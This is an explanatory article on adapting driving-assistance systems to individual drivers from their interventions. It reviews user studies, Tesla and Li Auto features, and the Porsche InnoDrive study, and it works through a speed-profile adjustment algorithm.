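# Adapting a driving assistant to one driver from a few dozen hours of use

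## What a driving assistant can adapt to one driver

A driving assistant is a system that steers, brakes or accelerates a car for long stretches while the driver supervises. Makers ship the same version to everyone, called the base system, and drivers then correct its behaviour. They press the accelerator when the car is too slow, lower the set speed in a village, or take the wheel in a car park because they dislike the space the car has picked. An intervention is any such action that overrides or adjusts the assistant. Personalising the assistant means changing its behaviour to suit one driver, ideally so that the driver doesn't have to keep making the same corrections.

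### Levels of assistance

SAE International, an engineering association, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At level 1 the car controls either its speed or its steering, and at level 2 it controls both at once. At both levels the driver has to watch the road. Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and slows down to keep its distance from the car ahead. Lane centring steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane. Either one alone is a level 1 system, and the two working together are a level 2 system.

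End-to-end supervised driving does far more and is still level 2. A neural network takes in camera images and outputs a path for the car, through junctions and turns as well as along motorways. The most frequent example here is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which Tesla renamed Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe after Germany called the old name misleading (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*). The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, treats FSD as a level 2 system and holds that such systems need continuous supervision. The level therefore describes the driver's duties, not how well the car drives.

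An assistant also has an operational design domain, meaning the roads and conditions for which its maker designed it. Tesla's US owner's manual, in the chapter *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, limits the company's cruise control and lane centring to multi-lane roads with clear markings, but allows Full Self-Driving on any type of road, including residential streets. The domain determines what the assistant can adapt to a driver. A motorway assistant never chooses a parking space, so it has no use for a driver's parking preferences. And when a driver takes over because the system cannot handle a road, the takeover reveals little about the driver's preferences.

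### What can differ from one driver to the next

Driving is usually divided into three steps (Hu, Chang and Wang, 2025, *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning*), and drivers differ at each one. Route planning finds the way from start to destination. Behaviour planning decides whether to follow, yield or change lanes, and trajectory planning works out the exact path and speed over the next few seconds.

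| Behaviour | What a driver may want changed | Usual unit | Planning step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route | Which of several roads to the same place | Extra minutes accepted | Route |
| Parking place | Which space, and which way the car faces | Map position in metres, heading in degrees | Route (its end point) |
| Lane-change readiness | How slow the car ahead must be before overtaking | km/h below the desired speed | Behaviour |
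| Speed offset | How far above or below the limit to drive | km/h or per cent | Trajectory |
| Time gap | How closely to follow | Seconds | Trajectory |
| Braking point | How early to slow for a queue or a stop line | Metres or seconds before it | Trajectory |
| Acceleration | How briskly to pull away | m/s² | Trajectory |
| Lane position | How far from the lane's centre to drive | Centimetres | Trajectory |

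The time gap is the number of seconds between the car ahead passing a point and the driver's own car passing it. At 108 km/h (30 metres a second), a gap of 1.5 seconds is 45 metres and a gap of 2 seconds is 60 metres, a difference of about three car lengths.

Engineers commonly write trajectory planning as an optimisation problem, and the form of the problem shows where a preference can go. In the version that Hu and colleagues give, the planner looks a fixed number of steps ahead and picks the control inputs u₁, u₂, … (steering and acceleration) that make a total cost as small as possible:

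J₁(x₁, u₁) + J₂(x₂, u₂) + … + a cost on the final state

Here xᵢ is the state of the car at step i, such as its position and speed. The planner must respect the car's dynamics, which determine how each state follows from the one before, keep states and controls within their bounds, and keep every state free of collisions. A driver's preferences can go into the cost J, where a heavier penalty on hard braking gives a gentler ride. Collision avoidance is a constraint, and a preference for brisk driving should not loosen it. An end-to-end network doesn't visibly separate the cost from the constraints, which makes it harder to personalise the cost without affecting the constraints.

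One person also doesn't always want the same thing. Lang Xianpeng, who heads autonomous driving at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, says in 42HOW's *LI Auto i8 Launches* that people drive differently alone than with their family in the car. The company once aimed to imitate a veteran driver, but dropped that aim because such a driver may be comfortable at the wheel while the passengers are not. A table like the one above, filled in once per driver, is therefore a simplification.

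### Four ways to personalise

The running example from here on is a driver with 40 hours of assisted driving. For illustration, this driver makes two half-hour commutes on each of 40 working days at an average of 50 km/h, for a total of 80 trips and 2,000 kilometres. A car that records its distance to the vehicle ahead ten times a second could collect up to 1.44 million readings, although neighbouring readings would be nearly identical. It would record only 80 arrivals, 40 at home and 40 at work. How useful these hours are depends on what the maker tries to do with them.

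Fixed modes need no data from the individual driver, because the maker tunes each mode once for everybody and the car stores only the driver's choice. Tesla introduced three modes in an early test version of FSD, named Chill, Average and Assertive. Not Tesla App's *Tesla introduces Autopilot driving styles* describes how the choice changed following distance and acceleration together. US cars now have five speed profiles, from Sloth, which stays under the limit, through Chill, Standard and Hurry to Mad Max. The Australian version that The Driven tried in June 2026 had four.

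Picking one mode out of five conveys at most about 2.3 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 5), which is too little to set each of the eight rows in the table above separately. Modes also tie behaviours together. Tesla's faster profiles change lanes more often, so no profile suits a driver who wants to overtake readily while keeping to the limit. Software updates can also change how a profile drives without changing its name. *特斯拉确认不会恢复 FSD 用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (IT之家, a Chinese technology site, August 2026) reported that the profiles shift from one version to the next. Some owners complained that Standard drove too fast, while others found Mad Max driving below the limit.

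With manual settings, the driver chooses a number. Tesla's manual for the Netherlands describes two such settings in a chapter headed *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*. One is a speed offset, which is a fixed percentage above the detected limit, and the other is a maximum speed that the driver can change with a scroll button. The assistant picks its own speed below that maximum. Such a setting takes one action from the driver and almost no computing, but the same number applies everywhere. An offset of 10 per cent adds 5 km/h in a 50 zone and 12 km/h in a 120 zone, whatever the street looks like. Many of the behaviours in the table are also hard to set this way, since few people could state their preferred braking point in metres.

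Online learning takes the number from the driver's behaviour instead. The system keeps a preference model, a small store of what one driver wants, and updates it during or between drives while the base system stays the same. The store may hold numbers, places or a learned vector. In the simplest case, each correction moves a number part of the way towards what the driver just did. Suppose the assistant follows at 1.8 seconds, the driver keeps closing the gap to 1.4, and each correction removes a tenth of the remaining difference. After ten corrections the assistant follows at 1.54 seconds, and after twenty at 1.45. The arithmetic is trivial for a car's computer, and the result fits in a few bytes. Deciding which corrections express a preference is harder, because a driver who brakes for a child near the kerb is not asking for a longer time gap.

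Storage and data requirements rule out retraining the base system for each driver, though in principle this would capture everything, including habits that nobody thought to put in a table. FSD version 15 uses a network of about 3 billion parameters, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD v15's 'Reality View' has one complaint* (2026). At one byte per parameter, each driver's copy would take 3 gigabytes, and copies for a million drivers would take 3 petabytes. The bigger problem is that one driver provides too little data. Li Auto told 42HOW that it had gathered 1.2 billion kilometres of usable driving data by July 2025, and the example driver's 2,000 kilometres are one part in 600,000 of that.

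A retrained model also needs retesting. Li Auto ran 40 million test kilometres in the first half of 2025, nearly all in simulation, at an average of 0.5 yuan per kilometre. That came to about 20 million yuan for versions that all its customers share. No maker could spend even a small fraction of that on each customer, and do so again whenever the base system changes.

*特斯拉FSD新能力曝光*, a July 2026 commentary on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reached the same conclusion about Tesla. It considered one model per driver the least likely design and a light preference layer on top of a common base model more plausible. The base model would determine whether a manoeuvre is permissible, and the layer would determine whether this driver likes it. This is an inference, since Tesla has published no design, but the costs also favour it. The layer can be a list of settings or a driver embedding,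 which is a short list of numbers that represents one driver and enters the network as an extra input.

### What is on the road in December 2026

The products that drivers can use today mostly remember choices. In US Teslas, the selected speed profile carries over to the next drive and is saved in the driver profile, so two people who share a car can each have their own. According to the manual, the driver can also choose to park or stop at the kerb on arrival, and if parking, the kind of space, and the car defaults to the same behaviour on the next trip to that destination. Neither feature infers the driver's preferences.

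Tesla took its first clear step beyond this with FSD version 15, which it began sending to early access members on 21 November 2026. The release notes, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), list better selection of parking places through "personalized parking history" and a map showing several parking options at the destination. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, set the wide release for December. The notes don't include figures for how often the car now picks the right space or how many visits it needs first.

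The other learned preferences in the release are not specific to one driver. Navigation at the start and end of a trip now comes from a model trained on the whole fleet's route preferences, so every driver gets the same improvements. (The rule for speed cameras and the looser attention monitoring in the faster profiles concern a separate question, what a car ought to learn.) Tesla announced Preferred Routes, a feature for a driver's own routes, in July, according to Teslarati's *Tesla is about to make parking in busy lots less stressful* (2026). The update meant to contain it began reaching cars later that month, but Teslarati's *Tesla Summer Update begins rolling out* (2026) noted that some of the update's features had yet to appear.

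Musk had promised the parking memory in June. Tesla North's *Tesla FSD Will Soon Remember Your Parking Preferences, Says Musk* quotes his exchange with an owner who had used FSD for 96 per cent of recent mileage and took over only when backing down an awkward ramp into a garage. Musk replied that coming releases would remember where to go at home, at the office and at the school drop-off. He added that parking at the destination was "by far the biggest reason" for interventions and that critical safety interventions were extremely rare. If he is right, most corrections reflect preferences that a system could learn. But Musk gave no numbers, and IT之家 names unsuitable speed as another common reason for taking over.

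Musk made a broader promise on 18 July, after an owner complained that the car leaves the carpool lane or the fast lane too early. He replied that cars would start to "remember your specific interventions" and match each person's preferences, according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk says your Tesla will start to learn your individual preferences* (2026). He gave no date, and the version 15 notes contain nothing so general. The same article suggests that cars may already be learning a little, because FSD handled one unusual stop sign on the writer's regular route better than similar signs elsewhere. This is weak evidence, since the base system may handle that junction better for every driver.

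Tesla has removed a manual speed setting before delivering the learning that is to replace it. Version 14, released in 2025, changed the scroll wheel from setting a precise speed offset to switching between profiles, according to the release notes in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20*. In August 2026 Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, ruled out bringing back the old control. EVANNEX's *Tesla Just Confirmed Max Speed Control Is Not Coming Back to FSD* quotes him as calling maximum-speed control "an anti pattern" and saying the company is working on "better learning of user's implied preferences", which also has no release date.

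Some owners object that they are still responsible for what the car does. SlashGear's *Man Gets Busted For Speeding* describes a case that month in which police stopped a Tesla doing 64 mph in a 45 mph zone and rejected the driver's plea that FSD had been in control. A columnist for Electrek (2026) had asked for the custom offset back in July, and was meanwhile using FSD on the highway and driving side streets by hand. The objection is strong as long as the learning is only promised, because a driver who has spent 40 hours correcting the car can still adjust its speed only by choosing one of five profiles or using the pedal.

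Li Auto instead ties memory to stretches of road. Its driving model combines vision, language and action, and the company scheduled it for customers' cars from August 2025. According to the company, the model can set the speed on a given stretch from past drives, such as returning to 80 km/h where the driver chose that speed before, and it also accepts spoken requests to slow down or change lanes. 42HOW's reporters rode mainly inside the Li Auto campus at about 10 km/h, so they did not test whether it remembers road speeds. Gasgoo's *Li Auto OTA 8.2 Update Released, Enhanced VLA Driver Model Launches* covers a January 2026 update that made car-following smoother for all owners alike through further training of the base model.

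Tesla has disclosed little about how its own memory works. As of July, it had not said whether several drivers of one car get separate preferences, or whether the learning happens in the car or in the cloud (赵, 2026, *特斯拉FSD更懂车主了！马斯克剧透智驾新进展，正个性化学习车主驾驶偏好*). The version 15 notes don't cover either point. Without separate preferences, the parking memory could send a couple who share a car and work in different buildings on the same site to each other's spaces.

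## Working out what the driver wants from ordinary driving

People may not want a car to drive them the way they drive themselves, and experiments on this have given conflicting results. Yet in most research on personalised cruise control, engineers assume that the assistant should copy the driver's driving style, meaning how that person drives by hand. They record somebody driving, fit a model to the recording and judge the model by how closely it reproduces the recording. This is convenient because a car can collect the data before the driver has ever used the assistant.

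### Do drivers want the car to drive as they do?

Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested 15 students in a driving simulator. Each student first drove a 9.6-mile course by hand. In a later session, they rode as passengers through parts of the same course in four styles: their own, another student's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the recordings so that nobody would recognise their own driving. They scored how defensive each style was by averaging measures such as the distance to the car ahead, the time gap and the speed in turns.

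On average the students preferred a more defensive style than their own, and nine of the 15 chose a different style on at least one of the four driving tasks. Most didn't realise this. On each task, between 80 and 93 per cent preferred the style they thought was theirs, but between 46 and 67 per cent were wrong about which style that was. The style they preferred had a correlation of 0.86 with the style they thought was theirs, which had a correlation of only 0.40 with their real style.

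This evidence is weaker than its statistics suggest. The main test (p = 0.012) treats about 60 choices as independent observations, although they came from 15 people. The simulator also gave no sense of motion. The effect was clear on only two of the four tasks. On another, several students already left more room than the defensive car did, and the average choice was more aggressive than their own driving.

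Yusof, Karjanto and colleagues got a similar result on real roads in *The exploration of autonomous vehicle driving styles* (2016). They told passengers in the back seat that the car was driving itself, but a human drove it in aggressive, defensive and very defensive styles. They had used a questionnaire to sort the passengers into assertive and defensive drivers, and both groups liked the defensive ride best. It is unclear how far this applies to someone in the driver's seat.

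*Should my car drive as I do?* (Griesche, Nicolay and colleagues, 2016) found more support for copying the driver. Participants overtook slower cars in a simulator and later experienced recorded driving styles, including their own. They generally preferred a style similar to their own, though they didn't always rate their own best, and all disliked the most aggressive driving. A related conference talk, *Should my vehicle drive as I do?*, describes 35 drivers who compared their own style with four typical ones. Many liked their own, but not in every situation, and the great majority liked certain typical styles. In situations where drivers don't like their own style, a maker could do well with one good standard setting and no personalisation.

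Ma and Zhang's (2021) results also favoured the driver's own style. They used a questionnaire to sort drivers into aggressive and defensive, then had each person try an aggressive and a defensive automated style in a simulator. According to Schwager (2026), in *Optimization and Personalization of Assisted Driving Functions based on Implicit Driver Feedback*, a doctoral thesis from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, drivers trusted the matching style more and took over from it less often. But with only two styles available, an aggressive driver who wants a slightly gentler ride will still choose the aggressive one, so the result is compatible with Basu and colleagues' findings.

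De Gelder and colleagues (2016), whose work Schwager also reviews, came closest to ordinary use. They put 20 people in the driver's seat of a real car and had its adaptive cruise control close the gap to a vehicle ahead in several ways. Most people preferred a setting near their own driving, with a trend towards slightly more caution. Five of the eight studies in Schwager's review found at least a tendency in that direction. Together, the conflicting findings suggest that people want something near their own style but usually a little more defensive, with the size of the shift depending on the situation.

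In 2026, researchers were still testing whether the way people drive matches the way they want the car to drive. *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Shah, Weber and Luedtke, 2026) starts from earlier findings that people settle on stable preferences when an intuitive interface lets them adjust the car's style. If that holds, a system can learn the preferred style from those adjustments, without using manual driving at all.

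Manual driving is still useful as a starting estimate. If someone follows at 1.2 seconds by hand, a system might start at 1.4 seconds and adjust as the driver corrects the active assistant (both numbers are illustrative). A driver can want the car to go slower than they would drive by hand but faster than the base system does. In Schwager's own study, drivers asked for more speed in 86 per cent of the corrections that expressed a preference, so the system should not assume that "more defensive" means slower than the base system.

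### A week of commuting with the reasons recorded

Earlier researchers had mostly guessed at the reasons for interventions by looking at the data afterwards. Schwager asked the drivers. The work was done with Porsche and used InnoDrive, a level 1 system that controls speed but not steering. It picks the lowest of three speeds:

speed = min(set speed, comfortable speed for the bend, speed that keeps a safe distance)

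The set speed follows the legal limit unless the driver changes it, and any change lasts only until the next speed limit. InnoDrive slows for bends, turns and roundabouts, but it doesn't react to red lights or crossing traffic.

Twenty-six employees from Porsche's driver assistance department took part, none of whom had helped to develop InnoDrive. Each commuted in a test car for about a week on country roads, in villages and on motorways around Mönsheim in south-western Germany. After every intervention, they tapped a phone on the windscreen and said what they had done, in what situation, why, and what the car should have done instead. Schwager lost four people's data to technical faults and excluded five more people because they had made poor recordings or had not followed the instructions, which left 17.

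Those 17 drivers intervened 3,347 times in 92.8 hours and 4,334 kilometres, or about 36 times an hour. (The thesis also gives an average of 0.64 a minute, or 38 an hour.) Of the 3,347 interventions, 1,917, or 57 per cent, were voluntary, meaning that the driver chose to intervene in a situation within the operational design domain. Averaging each driver's share, so that long commutes don't dominate, gives 53 per cent. On the same basis, 27 per cent were necessary because the situation was outside the domain, such as a red light, and 13 per cent made up for a misread speed limit or a wrongly detected vehicle. The rest were unintentional, unexplained or too rare to classify.

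Drivers who intervened more often were less satisfied. The rank correlation between interventions per minute and satisfaction was −0.60 (p = 0.011), and for voluntary interventions alone it was −0.59. For interventions outside the domain the car was designed to handle, it was −0.32, which could be chance with only 17 drivers. Schwager suggests that drivers forgive the car in those situations. A fussy driver may both intervene more and give lower ratings, so the correlation doesn't show that fewer interventions would make a driver more satisfied. However, all 17 drivers said that needing to intervene less would make them more satisfied.

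### What each kind of feedback shows

The drivers' spoken reasons can be used to check how often their use of each control reflected a preference. The counts below are calculated from the shares in the thesis.

| Driver's action | Times used | Share expressing a preference |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing the accelerator | 1,457 | 64% |
| Pressing the brake | 915 | 16% |
| Raising the set speed | 796 | 91% |
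| Lowering the set speed | 113 | 78% |
| Switching off with the lever | 66 | 41% |

A pedal press shows whether the driver sped up or slowed down, and where. Pressing the accelerator usually means that the driver wanted to go faster there, but drivers also press it to overtake, merge and pull away after a stop. The brake is a poor guide by itself, because five out of six presses had a cause other than wanting a lower speed, mostly other traffic or a red light. Counting presses of both pedals together also hides whether the driver wants to go faster or slower. In another study that Schwager reviews, Lee and colleagues (2021) drove people through simulated junctions in a conservative, a moderate and an aggressive style. The total number of interventions was the same for all three, but people pressed the accelerator more with the conservative style and braked more with the aggressive one.

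Set-speed changes are the clearest evidence in the table of what the driver wants, because the driver chooses an exact speed and nobody in the Porsche study used this control to handle a situation the system wasn't designed for. The main source of error is a wrong speed limit. If the camera misreads a sign and the driver raises the set speed, the driver is correcting a mistake rather than showing a preference. A system can also count the same preference twice, since drivers often pressed the accelerator to speed up and then raised the set speed to match.

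A disengagement, in which the driver switches the assistant off or takes the wheel, shows only that the driver wanted control, not what for, so the system has to look at what the driver does over the next few seconds. Schwager describes how Gershon and colleagues (2021) followed 14 drivers of Cadillac's Super Cruise, a hands-free level 2 system for motorways, for a month each. Drivers started 84 per cent of the 2,610 takeovers, but they turned off all assistance at once in only 17 per cent of those. In most of the others, they dropped from Super Cruise to plain adaptive cruise control, for instance to change lanes by hand. Two people sorted the 399 full disengagements by hand and attributed 56 per cent to an immediate reaction and 32 per cent to longer-term planning. Without the drivers' own reasons, they could not tell which reflected a preference.

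Spoken requests can supply the missing reason. "Brake later here" specifies a behaviour, how to change it and where, which no pedal press does. Schwager distinguished 55 intentions in the Porsche recordings, such as wanting to take a roundabout faster. But even with written instructions, volunteers left 105 interventions unexplained, and Schwager had to discard five other people's data. Ordinary drivers will talk to the car less. A request may also be vague, since "slow down" doesn't specify how much or whether it applies tomorrow.

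Drivers' answers to questions suffer from the problem that Basu and colleagues found. People may describe their own driving inaccurately, so "drive like me" can mean a style quite unlike their own. Questions work better after an experience, such as asking after a roundabout whether the car went too slowly. But each question takes attention, and a driver who has to supervise the car has little to spare.

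By far the most common signal is silence, when the driver doesn't intervene. It often means that the car did well enough. The Porsche drivers gave an average rating of 3.9 out of 5 to the car's behaviour in situations where they hadn't intervened. But some admitted that they let small or brief annoyances pass. One driver with a long commute grew tired of correcting the car and came to accept its behaviour. Another felt that correcting it was futile because it would do the same thing the next day. The drivers also made significantly fewer voluntary interventions on their first commute than on later ones, so silence from a new user is especially hard to interpret. Silence should count as approval only when the driver was free to intervene, since a driver stuck behind a slow lorry can't show that they would like to go faster.

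### Late and exaggerated corrections

Even a correction that clearly expresses a preference is an inaccurate record of it. The driver has to notice that something is wrong, decide to act and move a foot, so the behaviour they disliked happened before the pedal went down. At 100 km/h, the car travels 28 metres for every second of this delay. While labelling the Porsche data, Schwager also noticed that annoyed drivers tended to press the pedal much harder than they needed to.

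Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, give an example from the same data. A car approached two successive reductions in the speed limit and slowed down early for each, as designed. The driver pressed the accelerator four times, and each time the car resumed braking as soon as the pedal came up. Afterwards the driver asked for a later and smoother deceleration. The recorded speeds show four lurches, and a system that copied them would reproduce the lurches. (The researchers built a method that compensates for both effects and tested it with 43 people in a simulator.)

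Expert Intervention Learning, a method by Spencer and colleagues (2022), handles the delay by labelling the moments around a correction. It assumes that the supervisor tolerates anything inside a "good enough" region and steps in only after the machine has left it. The supervisor never draws this region. The method infers it from the timing, in these steps:

1. It labels driving without intervention as good.
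2. It relabels a short stretch before the intervention as bad, because the supervisor was already reacting to something.
3. It labels the whole intervention as such, and its opening stretch also as bad, because the car has not yet got back into the region.
4. It labels the remainder of the intervention, and the driving after the handover, as good.

Suppose a driver steers a drifting car back to the middle of its lane between second 100 and second 104, and the short stretches just before and just after second 100 each last one second. The driving is labelled good up to second 99, bad from second 99 to second 101, and good again after that. Seconds 100 to 104 are also labelled as an intervention. Training then makes the machine's actions in the bad stretch less likely, and makes the good driving and the driver's own actions more likely.

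The method is attractive because it learns from the moments when the driver doesn't intervene as well as from corrections, but in a car this is also a weakness. If the driver with the long commute has given up correcting the assistant, the method would count that as approval. And if the driver brakes for a child near the kerb, it labels the second before as bad, even though the driving was fine. Schwager mentions two more limits, which Spencer and colleagues also acknowledge. The method is designed only to reach good-enough behaviour, and it soon stops improving if the supervisor is inconsistent. A carmaker would have to remove the corrections that don't express a preference before labelling driving this way.

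### Sorting the corrections automatically

Drivers won't keep explaining 36 interventions an hour to a phone for long, so Schwager trained a classifier to infer the reasons from the car's own signals. These included speed, pedal positions, the state of the assistant and the distance to the next roundabout, turn or change of speed limit. Its input also covered the ten seconds before and after each pedal press. The most accurate version, called ROCKET, passes the signals through several thousand random filters, takes two simple measurements from each result and feeds them to a linear model.

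It only had to classify pedal presses, because Schwager treated every deliberate set-speed change as useful, since drivers never made one outside the domain. A pedal press was useful if it expressed a preference on an open road or corrected a wrong speed limit. It was not useful if it corrected the distance to a car ahead, because the planned system would adjust speeds only at fixed places.

ROCKET reached an F1 score of 92.1 per cent on this two-way choice. The F1 score combines the share of selected items that are correct with the share of relevant items that are found. A crude rule that accepts every accelerator press and rejects every brake press scores 75.1 per cent, so the choice of pedal alone accounts for about half of the possible improvement over guessing. ROCKET scored 77.7 per cent when it had to pick the exact reason from 29. Location mattered most. Scrambling the distance to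 the next roundabout lowered the score on the 29-way task by 26 percentage points, while scrambling the accelerator signal lowered it by 1.4.

With the individual classes combined, ROCKET recognised about 98 per cent of drivers' presses for more speed but only about 61 per cent of those for less. It missed 46 per cent of the wishes to take a turn more slowly, mostly because it mistook them for giving way. The car's recorded signals contained no information about crossing traffic, so the two cases looked the same. A system that learned from this classifier would pick up requests to speed up more reliably than requests to slow down, a dangerous bias that the overall score does not show. All the data came from the same 17 people, and Schwager says that the classifier still needs testing on other people.

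### The same driver at different places

Knowing that a correction was voluntary doesn't yet show how widely it applies. Someone who speeds up in one roundabout may want to take every roundabout faster, or may dislike only how the car handles that one. Schwager tested this by computing an intervention rate:

rate = passes on which the driver intervened ÷ passes on which the driver could have intervened

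The analysis covered straight roads, rising and falling speed limits, roundabouts, curves and turns, with separate rates for speeding up and slowing down. It excluded driving behind a slower vehicle.

No single change would have suited every driver. Even in roundabouts, where drivers most wanted to go faster, they sped up on 66 per cent of passes and left the car alone on 32 per cent. Few drivers were consistent within a type of situation either. Four of the 17 intervened in the same direction on at least 90 per cent of their roundabout passes, and no driver did so in any other type of situation.

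Individual drivers differed. One sped up on 91 per cent of passes through roundabouts but rarely intervened on straight roads or at changes of speed limit, and another hardly intervened anywhere. Schwager also reports a statistically significant test for such differences. As the thesis describes it, though, the test compares ten measures across the 17 drivers, so it shows differences between the measures rather than between the drivers.

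Drivers were much more consistent at particular places. Schwager looked at 1,185 pairs of one driver and one place with at least three usable passes:

- In 29 per cent of the pairs the driver intervened on at least two-thirds of the passes.
- In 59 per cent the driver intervened on a quarter of them or fewer.
- In 12 per cent the rate lay in between, and Schwager called the behaviour inconsistent.

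The first group accounted for 84 per cent of the 1,500 voluntary interventions at these places.

These figures somewhat overstate how consistent the drivers are. With three passes, two interventions are enough to count as consistent, so a driver who intervened at random half the time would meet that threshold at half of all places. The 84 per cent is also high partly because the definition selects places with many interventions. More passes would solve the problem, since over 40 passes the same random driver would intervene on at least two-thirds of them only about 2 per cent of the time.

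### Whose wish it was

A pedal press doesn't show who is driving. In the Porsche study each participant had a car to themselves for the week, so the data can't show how often the system would confuse drivers who share one. Suppose two people share a car equally, and one always speeds up in a certain roundabout while the other never does. The car records interventions on half of the passes. Schwager's thresholds class this as inconsistent behaviour, so the system learns nothing for either driver. If the first person drives three times as often as the second, the rate rises to 75 per cent, and the car starts taking the roundabout faster for both of them. Separate driver profiles prevent this only if people remember to switch them.

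A passenger's wish is harder to detect, because the driver carries it out. When someone in the back feels sick and the driver lowers the set speed, the car records a voluntary change by the driver, with no sign that it was for the passenger. Seat sensors could let the system keep a separate record for trips with passengers, which would fit Li Auto's observation that people drive differently with their family on board. However, each record would then contain less data.

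Haste is the easiest case to distinguish from a preference, provided that it is rare. A driver who is late on four mornings out of 40 and speeds up at the same place each time does so on 10 per cent of passes, well below the level at which Schwager would change anything. But if two of those mornings fall within the first three passes, the haste looks like a firm preference. Requiring repetition also filters out most slips of the foot, since few people make the same slip twice at the same spot. It doesn't help when the cause itself repeats. If a driver is late every Monday, the system can detect the pattern only if it stores the day along with the place.

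### How many corrections 40 hours yield

The example driver's commute resembles those in the Porsche study. The driver averages 50 km/h and takes 30 minutes per trip, compared with 47 km/h and 36 minutes in the study. Scaling the study's totals from 92.8 hours to 40 hours gives about 1,440 interventions, of which 826 are voluntary.

| What the driver adjusted | Porsche study, 92.8 hours | Expected in 40 hours |
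|---|---|---|
| Speed on straight roads | 968 | 417 |
| Speed in curves, turns and roundabouts | 458 | 197 |
| When to change speed for a new limit | 366 | 158 |
| How hard to accelerate | 79 | 34 |
| Distance to the car ahead | 46 | 20 |
| All voluntary interventions | 1,917 | 826 |

The top three rows, about 770 corrections, are tied to particular places. An automatic classifier like Schwager's misses 5 per cent of the useful pedal presses, so it would lose about 20 of these corrections. If 84 per cent of the rest fall at places where the driver corrects consistently, roughly 630 are usable. The classifier would also let in about 70 individual presses unrelated to preferences.

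Most of the 630 corrections repeat each other. Over 80 trips, they come to about eight a trip. A driver who makes them at the same places every day is making corrections at about eight to 12 places on the way to work and as many on the way home. Forty hours therefore give reliable information about roughly 20 places and very little about any other road.

Corrections are rarest for the time gap, the setting that most research on personalised cruise control concentrates on. The driver's 1.44 million distance readings would contain only about 20 corrections, or one every two hours. The number is low partly because the Porsche drivers could choose their preferred gap with a lever, and Schwager didn't count those choices as interventions. A system meant to learn the preferred gap should record the lever setting first.

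All these numbers are averages over drivers who differed widely, and they come from a car that never learned. InnoDrive also sticks to the legal limit, which leads drivers to correct it on straight roads, so an assistant that already drives a little faster would receive fewer corrections. Drivers will also make fewer corrections as a car that does learn improves. The study has no correction rates for lane position or parking, because InnoDrive doesn't steer.

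## Remembering corrections at particular places

The simplest learning method, a place memory, stores a changed speed for one stretch of road and uses it the next time the same driver passes. It suits drivers who consistently correct the car in one bend but leave it alone in similar ones. *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (2024), an earlier paper on the Porsche road study, explains that InnoDrive already uses map data on speed limits and the shape of the road to compute a speed profile, which is a planned speed for every point on the road ahead. A place memory only has to replace parts of that profile, so it adds little to the system.

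The system first has to decide what counts as the same place. In the road data, Schwager grouped passes that lay within 100 metres of each other, or within 1,000 metres on straight roads, and separated them by direction of travel. At turns and roundabouts, both the entry and the exit had to match. The system therefore treats a roundabout on the way to work as a different place on the way home, and a correction made in one direction does not apply in the other.

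### From a correction to a new speed profile

Schwager and colleagues' speed profile adjustment algorithm handles pedal presses and set-speed changes differently, because drivers press a pedal late and often too hard, but choose a set speed deliberately.

After a drive, the algorithm takes each pedal correction and stretches it backwards, so that it also covers the moments that bothered the driver. Each recorded position d moves to

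d′ = d − α × (d_end − d)

where d_end is the position at which the correction ended and α is normally 0.5. Suppose the driver presses the accelerator from 100 m to 160 m along a road (the numbers in this example are illustrative). The start moves back by half of 60 metres, to 70 m. The midpoint moves from 130 m to 115 m, and the end stays at 160 m. The start may move back by no more than 3 seconds of driving, so that a long correction doesn't overwrite too much of the road before it. At 100 km/h, 3 seconds is 83 metres. A ten-second correction at that speed is 278 metres long, so the algorithm lowers its α from 0.5 to 0.3.

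Stretching can leave a jump in speed where the correction now begins. Say the car was slowing down and was doing 76 km/h at 70 m, but only 70 km/h when the driver pressed the pedal at 100 m. The stretched correction would then start 6 km/h too low. The algorithm adds this difference, Δv, at the start and lets it shrink evenly to zero at the end:

v′ = v + Δv × (1 − (d′ − d′_start) / (d_end − d′_start))

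The first speed rises by 6 km/h, the speed at 115 m by 3 km/h and the last speed not at all.

Next, the algorithm averages the corrected speed with the base speed at every point:

new speed = (base speed + corrected speed) / 2

It does this over the whole stretch where the two differ, including the gaps between presses when the car was returning to its own speed. Finally, a second-order Savitzky–Golay filter smooths the profile by replacing each value with that of a parabola fitted to its neighbours. The driver whose four presses had produced four lurches got a later and more gradual deceleration.

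The new profile becomes the base for the next drive, when the driver can correct it again. Suppose the driver wants 80 km/h where the base gives 70, and speeds up to 80 each time. Ignoring the smoothing, averaging brings the car to 75 km/h after the first correction, 77.5 after the second and 78.75 after the third. The gap halves each time but never closes, though most drivers will stop correcting once the car is close enough. Someone who tolerates a difference of 3 km/h will stop at 77.5. A driver who pushes the car to 90 gets the desired 80 after one correction. Averaging therefore works best for drivers who change the speed by about twice as much as they need to, and is slow for those who correct precisely.

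Schwager tuned these settings by judgement, looking at the profiles the algorithm produced for a catalogue of recorded corrections, because only a driver can tell whether a new profile is right.

Stretching is dangerous just after a bend. In one recorded drive, the car slowed to 30 km/h for a left turn, and the driver pressed the accelerator after the tightest point to leave the turn faster. A version of the algorithm without a safeguard moved this acceleration back over the braking, which raised the planned speed in the turn to about 50 km/h. The final version checks whether the base speed dips on the section of road it would overwrite. It divides the depth of the dip by the length of the section, reduces α in proportion to the result, and stops stretching at 0.1 km/h per metre. On the 90-metre section in the example, a dip of 4.5 km/h would halve α to 0.25, and a dip of 9 km/h would reduce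 it to zero. In the recorded turn, the dip was 0.47 km/h per metre, so the correction stayed where the driver had made it.

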